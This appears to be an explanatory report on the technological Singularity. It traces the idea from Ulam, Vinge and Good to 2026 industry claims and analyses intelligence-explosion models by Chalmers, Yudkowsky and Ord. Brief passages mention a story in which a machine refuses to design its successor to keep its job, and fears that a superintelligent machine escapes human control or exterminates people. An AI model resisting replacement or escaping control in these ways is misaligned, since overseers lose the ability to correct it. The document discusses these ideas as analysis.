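# The Technological Singularity and the Reaction to Its Critics

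## What people mean by the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a predicted transition driven by machines more intelligent than humans. People who expect it think that once such machines exist, technology will change so fast, or in such unfamiliar ways, that the past will be a poor guide to the future. Most versions of the prediction rest on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, the successor does the same, and human intelligence falls far behind.

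The idea of the Singularity dates from the middle of the twentieth century. For most of the time since, few people outside a small circle of mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists discussed it. By 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies were telling interviewers that the Singularity had begun. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean, because the word has at least three senses and a claim can be true in one and false in another.

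### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero, where its value grows without limit. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to technology in 1958, in a tribute to his late friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

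That remark does not mention thinking machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, added them to the idea. In a 1983 article for *Omni* magazine, he argued that creating intelligences greater than our own would bring a transition like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Ten years later, he made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He quoted Ulam's recollection and observed that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity, and without it he expected only a surplus of technology that people would never properly absorb.

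Vinge saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. AI is only one of these, though later discussion has mostly focused on it. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and the intellectual runaway would never start.

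Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the word to general readers with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. An annual Singularity Summit ran from 2006 to 2012. In 2009, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, an unaccredited institute that teaches executives about fast-moving technologies.

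### Three senses of one word

By 2007 the term had become muddled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, tried to clarify it in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). The essay divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools of thought and separated each school's modest core claim from a much bolder one.

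He called one school *accelerating change* and named Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, while technological progress keeps speeding up. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. Better tools help engineers build the next tools, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the level it has already reached. This makes its growth exponential, with each doubling taking the same amount of time. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argues that another then replaces it, as relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, then to integrated circuits, while the cost of a calculation kept falling. In a 2001 essay he estimated that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.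 The bold version of the claim is that such curves are smooth enough for forecasters to predict dates from them.

An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Its value is finite at every date, and any stretch of it looks like any other once the scale is adjusted. Kurzweil acknowledged this in his book. His date of 2045 is when he expects the new non-biological intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote. He chose that threshold, and a forecaster who agreed with him about everything else could choose one that falls ten years earlier or later.

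Vinge's school is called the *event horizon*, after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will be strange in kind, not just have better technology. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future" that moved closer the harder they tried to extrapolate. The school's bold claim is that prediction becomes impossible altogether. Yudkowsky explained the reasoning using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play chess at its level.

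The chess example does not fully support the bold claim. A spectator who cannot guess any of the machine's moves can still be confident that it will win. Similarly, someone who knows what a superhuman mind is trying to do might be able to predict some of its results quite well without being able to predict its methods.

Another meaning is the *intelligence explosion*, a term the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. This doesn't require progress to follow a smooth curve. In the bold form of the claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction splits more than one other. If the average is below one, the improvements die out, but if it is above one, they multiply until they reach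 physical limits, and progress moves at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another, while the three bold claims tend to conflict. It contradicts both of the other schools, for example, to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. One school holds that minds beyond ours are unpredictable, which would make the description worthless, and the other holds that they would speed up research, so the curve would not keep its old pace. Vinge's own essay shows how easily the senses blend, since he opens with accelerating progress, goes on to the opaque wall and puts a runaway at the centre.

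Yudkowsky also asked that anything called a thesis about the Singularity have premises and a conclusion. He gave the example of the Extropians, a futurist movement that had once defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest. Nothing follows from accepting that definition. He disliked a fourth usage, "apocalyptism", even more, and attributed it to people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. In this usage, the Singularity is some unspecified huge thing that some nerds believe is going to happen, which is too vague a claim to be right or wrong.

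Evidence about AI research can confirm or undermine the explosion sense more directly than the other two, because that sense involves a specific mechanism that operates through AI research.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

The Singularity is easily confused with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, while a superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The Singularity is a transition in the world, not a system, and either kind of system could exist without it.

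AGI could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Engineers might build an AI as able as a good researcher, then find further gains so hard that even a million copies of it add little each year. Vinge thought this unlikely. He wrote that if a machine can match human intelligence, there is "little doubt" that something more intelligent would follow shortly. That step needs a separate argument, and much of the dispute over the Singularity is about it. Superintelligence could also arrive slowly, over many decades of ordinary engineering. Writers call the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "takeoff", and they disagree about its speed even when they agree on the mechanism. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has called an intelligence explosion very likely while expecting a slow takeoff.

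Vinge distinguished two kinds of superintelligence: "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, where a thousand years of thoughts might never add up to one human insight. He suspected that most speculation pictured the weak kind and that the strong kind would matter more.

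### The hopeful and the fearful

In the rest of this report, a proponent is someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely enough to plan for, and a sceptic is someone who thinks it is unlikely, far off or badly defined. Neither term implies that the person would welcome the event or not, and proponents disagree sharply about that.

Kurzweil, Diamandis and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, are hopeful. Kurzweil and Diamandis expect abundance and longer lives, and Kurzweil also expects humans to merge with their machines. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, foresaw a decade in which intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" and people mostly adapt. Others are fearful, and Yudkowsky has become the best known of them. They think that a machine far cleverer than its makers may well escape their control and that the result could be human extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz,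 a widely read writer on AI who shares that fear, replied to Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He took up the same question of how the Singularity will turn out and objected that "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

Despite their difference in tone, both camps think that machines will surpass us and that the change may come soon. They disagree about whether anyone can control the result and, increasingly, about who should. In a July 2026 podcast interview, Altman called the visions of some rival companies "quite terrifying". In the fuller account in The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described the current fight as "AI authoritarianism or liberty". He fears concentrated power. The hopeful 2025 essay also listed the alignment problem, the task of getting AI systems to act on what people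 really want, as the first thing to solve.

Vinge belonged to both camps. He imagined a universe of "benevolent gods", and a few lines later he listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and added that it might not be the scariest. He called himself a technological optimist but said he would have been more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away. His example is a useful check on arguments that treat belief in the Singularity as wishful thinking or gloom, because he felt both hope and fear about the same forecast. The bold horizon claim, if true, would undermine both camps, because nobody could forecast paradise or extinction.

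### The claims that it has begun

In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." His essay dated 10 June 2025 begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". On a podcast on 25 July 2026, Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that it would be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had said more than once by May that the Singularity was here, and he said so again a few weeks before the podcast, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

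Altman's statements are the easiest to test because he has written the most. If they mean only that change is accelerating, they are defensible but nearly empty. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" and that it is all "one smooth curve". According to the Indian newspaper, he said again in the podcast that no single moment marked a tipping point. But if every point on the curve looks the same, we are "in" the Singularity today in the same sense that people were in 1995. Kurzweil avoids this problem by naming a threshold, and by that threshold Altman is about nineteen years early.

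Altman uses the phrase "event horizon," which belongs to Vinge's school, but he does not appear to share Vinge's view that prediction fails beyond the horizon. He goes on to predict that people in the 2030s will love their families and swim in lakes, and that robots may do real-world tasks in 2027. Perhaps he meant that nothing comes back from beyond a black hole's edge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that reading in an interview that The Week quotes. He said that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for good, while everything around them seems the same as before. This is a fair description of how a point of no return might feel, but this reading makes the claim very hard to check, since the absence of visible change would count as much for it as against it.

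Fortune (2025) read Altman's essay as a claim about the explosion, that AI had begun to improve itself, and thought new research might support him. Altman was more careful. He wrote that existing tools would help researchers build better AI. He said this "isn't the same thing" as a system that rewrites its own code without human help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". A year later, Bostrom spoke of "first stirrings". The claim could well be true in the core sense, since AI has begun to do some of the work of improving AI. The bold sense requires each gain to produce more than one further gain of the same size, which neither the essay nor the reported interview shows.

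Hassabis made a weaker claim that holds up better. His word "foothills" implies that a large change lies ahead, but not that progress is already rapid. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, a Romanian report that relays Business Insider, adds Hassabis's estimate that AI could have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Under the explosion sense, his remark is a forecast. Under the acceleration sense, it means roughly that the interesting part of the curve comes next.

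Others in the industry have offered different dates. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, announced in August 2026 that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January of that year. One would expect such a spread of dates if the speakers had no common test in mind.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, made this complaint at the end of July 2026. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined the term and nobody but him had asked them to. He also wrote that their job rewards outlandish statements, though that has no bearing on whether the statements are true. The rest of the post tests the claim against definitions Marcus supplied himself. He argued that we have no age of abundance, and that employers who boasted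 of replacing staff with AI are quietly rehiring. Technology has not slipped beyond human control, he argued, because we could still switch it off. People have not merged with computers, and the future is not yet opaque. He also judged AI to be nowhere near Good's machine, which surpasses every human at everything intellectual. Of ten tasks he had set in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, he counted at most two that current systems could do.

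Marcus is right about definitions, and this is a serious criticism, because even in his long essay Altman never specifies what evidence would show that the Singularity hasn't started. Marcus's tests are more mixed in quality. Rehiring is evidence about abundance and jobs, but it is little evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. The off switch matters if "beyond human control" is part of the definition, but Good treated control as a separate condition, so his intelligence explosion could happen under perfect control. The count of two in ten is Marcus's own, and he is a party to the bet. He also never tests the more modest claim that the loop has begun to close, which Altman's wording best supports. Marcus does expect superintelligence, though after this decade, if it arrives at a single moment at all, and he worries that it could get out of control without much better safety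 work.

Musk provided a sharper case in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On the 22nd, Musk wrote on X, as quoted in the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". This conflates superintelligence, which is a kind of system, with the Singularity, which is a transition. Even if the proof stands up, it is one achievement in one field by a person and a machine together, and Good's definition requires a machine that is far ahead in every field.

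Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his answer that we still have no cars that can drive themselves anywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and no robots that can match an untrained 8-year-old. Other users replied that the teenager had also had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's examples are stronger evidence against a general superintelligence than against an intelligence explosion, because designing better AI requires mathematics and programming much more than physical skills like driving. A system without those physical skills could still design better AI. Musk's post does not make clear which of the two he was claiming and, as El Cronista noted, he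 named no model and gave no specific evidence.

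## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, where he was one of the main users of the early computer Colossus. Between 1951 and 1965, he wrote several times about machines that design machines. Writers nearly always quote the 1965 version, but the earlier ones cover some things it leaves out.

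Good began with a sentence in a book review, *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951), where he guessed that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior once it could do its own programming. He described the explosion in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end, Good imagined that someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that people would no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human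 race, so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

He also expected little warning. A mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was close to a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

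In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. A small further increase in cost would let them build the baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. A footnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a fairly modest standard that involves nothing infinite. Good admitted that some ceiling might hold machines to useful but uninspired work, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He guessed 1978 as the date for the whole development.

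### The 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good never really defended this claim. He came closest a few pages later, when he tried to estimate the machine's value. Someone had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", so the value could be enormous and negative, since the human race might instead become redundant.

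Good made his famous argument in a single paragraph. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

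Many who quote the paragraph leave out that proviso. It shows that Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, rather than assuming people would already know. This arrangement is unreliable, because the machine's advice on control is only useful if the machine is already cooperative.

Good also answered two objections. One came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it would lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually with new equipment. The other came from the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence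 at double the cost. The paper offers little more than this guess to support the step from human-level ability to something far beyond it.

Four of the paper's roughly fifty pages discuss ultraintelligent machines and their value. Twenty cover cell assemblies, groups of neurons that fire together and, in the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory, correspond to concepts. Much of the rest deals with meaning, memory and information retrieval. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a vast artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement. That prediction has held up well, but his suggestion of connecting the network's parts with tiny radio transmitters has not.

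In his conclusions, which he described as primarily his own opinions, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He used the word "unquestionably" only for what would happen after it was built.

### Whether Good changed his mind

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, has reported that Good later took back the opening sentence. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalls his claim about survival and, writing in the third person, says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced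 by 'extinction.'" He called people lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

The note is probably genuine, since Barrat quotes it at some length and says exactly how he got it. But he is the only source for it, and he is careless with dates. He dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to 1962, two years after IBM supposedly asked Good to evaluate the perceptron, but Good had already described it at IBM in 1958. A reprint of Good's paper issued in 2005 by his university, Virginia Tech, still has the word "survival", but this is weak evidence against Barrat because reprints normally keep the original wording even if the author has changed his mind.

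Barrat overstates the change when he calls it a U-turn. Good had already raised the possibility of extermination in his IBM lecture, and had said in 1965 that the machine's value could be positive or negative. By 1998 he suspected it would be negative, but he still expected powerful machines and thought nobody could stop them from taking over.

### The premises, including the missing one

Good's paragraph is short enough to seem obvious. Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

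1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. A machine that designs better than the people who made it can design something better than itself.
4. The machine will actually do this, and so will its successors.
5. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.

Good gave some support for building an ultraintelligent machine, and his definition guarantees that it would be a better designer than any person. He also briefly addressed the possibility that it would refuse to design other machines. But he never argued that each improvement makes the next at least as easy to achieve, and without that premise, his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong.

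Even if every machine can design a better one, the total improvement can be very small. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of capability. It designs a successor that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, which designs one that scores 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in this series is better than its maker, and the series never ends, but no machine ever reaches 120.

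The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for machine intelligence at or above the human level, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of any human, and "AI++" for intelligence far greater still, or superintelligence. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. It follows that there will be AI++.

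Each of these claims carries the qualification "absent defeaters". Prinz (2013), summarising the argument, gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples. The argument also uses loose time frames, placing the arrival of AI within centuries and the later steps within decades. Prinz concluded that AI++ was not coming in the lifetime of anyone then alive, but "within centuries" also allows for a much earlier arrival.

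Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ is better than Good's guess about doubling the cost. Chalmers argued that engineers will probably create AI by a method they can extend, that is, improve to get a more intelligent system. Better programming or better machine learning could probably be extended in this way, whereas having children produces human-level intelligence by a method that nobody can extend.

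To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relied on his "proportionality thesis", which holds roughly that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design another 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, twenty-five steps multiply intelligence nearly elevenfold. The thesis is false in the series that never reaches 120.

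Chalmers named the premise that Good had left out, and he thought that denying it was the most promising way to resist the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed "a mild disappointment" that none had concentrated on this premise, the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers keeps the difficulty of the next improvement separate from the defeaters, so a defender of the argument cannot blame every failure on a defeater. A war that destroyed the chip factories would be a defeater, because it would stop capable systems from using their abilities. If the systems could use their abilities freely and each improvement was still harder than the last, the proportionality thesis would be wrong. Even if the thesis is right, it covers only the size of each step, and an explosion also depends on how long the steps take.

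### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the missing premise as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it think more or better. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much each round of investment adds to the AI's ability to make the next one.

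Yudkowsky started from the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team set off at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had alone given a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The growth rate of a reaction therefore depends heavily on how long each cycle takes.

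Yudkowsky said he did not mean Fermi's nuclear pile as an argument by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. An AI might work around an obstacle, while a pile cannot work around a control rod. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate when the reaction would start. Nobody in 2013 understood minds that well, so Yudkowsky hoped only to distinguish three broad outcomes.

In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns are too low to sustain growth. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance, so the return might be only the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work then gets back about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). If it reinvests that as well, the return rises to about 6.915, and further rounds add less than 0.00001. Machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might exist in this scenario, but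 they would cost too much for the little they added.

In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough to keep growth going. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy is already full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries, and it has grown more or less exponentially for decades. AI would gradually do more of the work, and the economy might come to double every few months, but no single machine would get far ahead of the others.

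Yudkowsky leaned towards an intelligence explosion, in which an AI can reinvest its gains quickly and with high returns. He pointed out that human discoveries, from farming to computers, have never let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic algorithms neurons run. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. He also argued that evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to humans, which suggests that substantial gains in intelligence do not become exponentially harder to find.

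The point about reinvestment is a good reason to expect AI to improve in ways that humans cannot. It doesn't show how large the returns will be, and the history of hominid evolution is only indirect evidence about software. Yudkowsky knew this and presented the size of the returns as an open problem. He said researchers should write down return curves precise enough that historical evidence could contradict them.

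### A worked example

Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before, so every step satisfies the proportionality thesis. The first new generation takes 12 months to build.

If the first generation takes 12 months and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, the times are 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. The total for any number of generations stays below 24 months, so infinitely many fit into two years and capability has no upper limit. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a model like this in 1985. The model becomes physically absurd after relatively few generations, since the tenth would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute.

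If each generation takes 12 months, capability doubles every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, and after ten years the machines are 1,024 times as capable as the first.

If each generation doubles capability but takes twice as long as the last, the first three take 12, 24 and 48 months, or 84 months in all. Capability is then 8 times its starting level, whereas annual doublings would have raised it to 128 times that level. Growth in this case is only linear, with capability increasing each year by an amount equal to its starting level.

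So the outcomes can differ greatly across the three cases even when each improvement is the same size. Good's missing premise covers the cases where each generation takes as long as the one before it or less. If each generation takes longer than the one before, machines that started level with humans would still far surpass us eventually, unless they ran into a limit, but this would take much longer, perhaps long enough for people to adapt.

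Economists and AI researchers often express the same idea as an equation. Let A be the capability of AI and let its rate of growth be

dA/dt = A^k

where k controls how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. When k is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of growth, and growth is exponential. When k is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, and when k is below 1 it less than doubles it. Starting from A = 1 at time zero, the equation gives these values:

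| Time | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 2.46 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 100.00 | 2.69 | 2.24 |

With k = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1. This corresponds to each generation being half as long as the one before. Generations of equal length correspond to k = 1, and generations that double in length correspond to k = 0. At t = 0.1 the three columns differ by at most about 1%, so someone who had seen only the beginning could easily mistake one for another.

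In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained where recent economic models get the exponent k. In these models, A is usually the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A doubles the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of computers can supply. Two effects weaken the feedback. Twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work, and new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then k = 1 + λ − β. Good's missing premise then becomes the condition that λ is at least as large as β, which someone could try to measure. When this condition holds, the extra labour makes up for the harder problems, and growth is at least exponential.

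Ord observed that a model of this kind describes an explosion of efficiency, with ever more AI workers of the same quality. Good, by contrast, was writing about machines that become more intelligent. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because the AI workers could also spend time making their successors more intelligent.

### Why faster than exponential need not mean infinite

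In the equation above, any value of k greater than 1, even 1.001, produces infinite capability at some finite date. Ord showed that this result is a product of the formula, and that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a literal singularity.

He replaced A^k with a general function f(A), which gives the speed of growth at each level of capability. A small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed, so the time to reach infinite capability is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If this integral is finite, capability becomes infinite at a definite date; otherwise it stays finite forever, however fast it grows.

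Suppose capability A grows at the rate f(A) = A log A. Growth is then faster than any exponential, because the growth rate itself keeps rising, but capability remains finite at every date because the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite. Starting from A = 2, capability reaches about 6.6 at time 1, about 168 at time 2 and about 1.1 million at time 3. Ord suggests that the number of AI researchers could grow this way if each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil preferred this equation too, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

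Such functions occupy a narrow zone between exponential growth and growth to infinity, and Ord says they would be of minor interest on their own. His stronger argument is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, but real feedback takes time. Someone has to design and manufacture a chip, or train a model, before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*, a term physicists also use for nuclear chain reactions.

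If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, even if every generation multiplies it a millionfold. Capability can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many generations fit before it, which requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Capability must also grow without bound as the generations pass, but adding one unit each time is enough for that.

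Shrinking intervals between generations are not enough for growth to reach infinity in a finite time. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, the first five take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, and the thousandth generation arrives after about 90 months. With a doubling at each generation, growth is far faster than exponential but is still finite at every point in time.

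A true minimum generation time is more likely. Ord thinks some parts of the loop, such as improving the software around a model, might take seconds, but developing a better way of pretraining models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Fast loops would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He therefore finds it plausible that AI research would accelerate as machines replaced people, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could fall no further, and level off as it approached some ceiling. The ceiling could come from hardware, algorithms, training data or the limits of intelligence itself.

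This counts against a literal singularity but does little to ease concerns about speed. If no generation in the halving example can take less than a month, capability has risen only 32-fold by month 24, instead of becoming infinite. But it then doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 in a year. Ord himself warns that AI research running at a constant ten times its human-only pace would fit a decade of progress into each year. Good's conclusion also survives, because machines can still leave human intelligence far behind if the ceiling on their intelligence is well above ours and they have enough time to approach it.

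### Why local measurements cannot settle it

Ord argues that measuring how the speed of AI progress depends on capability can provide evidence about whether an explosion is under way, but can't settle the question. If doubling capability more than doubles the speed, he counts that as evidence for an explosion, and he counts the opposite result as evidence against one.

The integral covers every level of capability, but researchers can measure only the levels they have reached. Suppose the speed of growth is A² until A reaches 1,000 and 1,000 times A from then on. Anyone measuring below 1,000 would see signs of a coming singularity, even though growth would be only exponential after that point. Returns could also be modest now and explosive later. Even a long record of measurements can support a forecast only if there is some reason to think the same formula will continue to hold.

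Rising growth rates are not enough for capability to reach infinity in finite time either. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. Some formulas that reach infinity in finite time are also nearly identical to ones that never do. If capability A grows at the speed A log A, it never reaches infinity, but raising the logarithm to the power 1.001 makes it do so in finite time. Tests of AI are far too noisy to detect such a small difference.

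Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period. Both descriptions are correct. Switching between a measure and its logarithm can't, however, turn finite growth into infinite growth.

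Some measures could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" based on how long a task takes a skilled human and how often AI succeeds at it. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on that kind of task, however long the task. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

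He suggests examining whether the returns rise or fall as capability grows, and how much further the generation time can shrink. Outsiders can't easily see how much further it can shrink, so he proposes that governments consider requiring the leading AI companies to report this, particularly for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

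## Objections to the argument and the evidence so far

Good imagined a series of machines, each more intelligent than the one before. Some critics don't think intelligence is a single thing that a machine can have more of. Others accept the comparison but expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, or expect the need for computing power and experiments to slow even a very intelligent researcher. For decades, supporters and critics had to argue from the history of other technologies. Economists and evaluators have now begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but as of November 2026 they disagreed about the results.

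### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

A calculator beats every human at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else. Critics who start from cases like this see an intelligent system as a mechanism suited to some problems and not others. They add that even a very clever system needs facts about the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting. The psychologist Steven Pinker made both points in 2026. If the critics are right, it makes little sense to place mice, people and superintelligence on a single scale, and Good's premise that people can build an ultraintelligent machine is too vague to assess.

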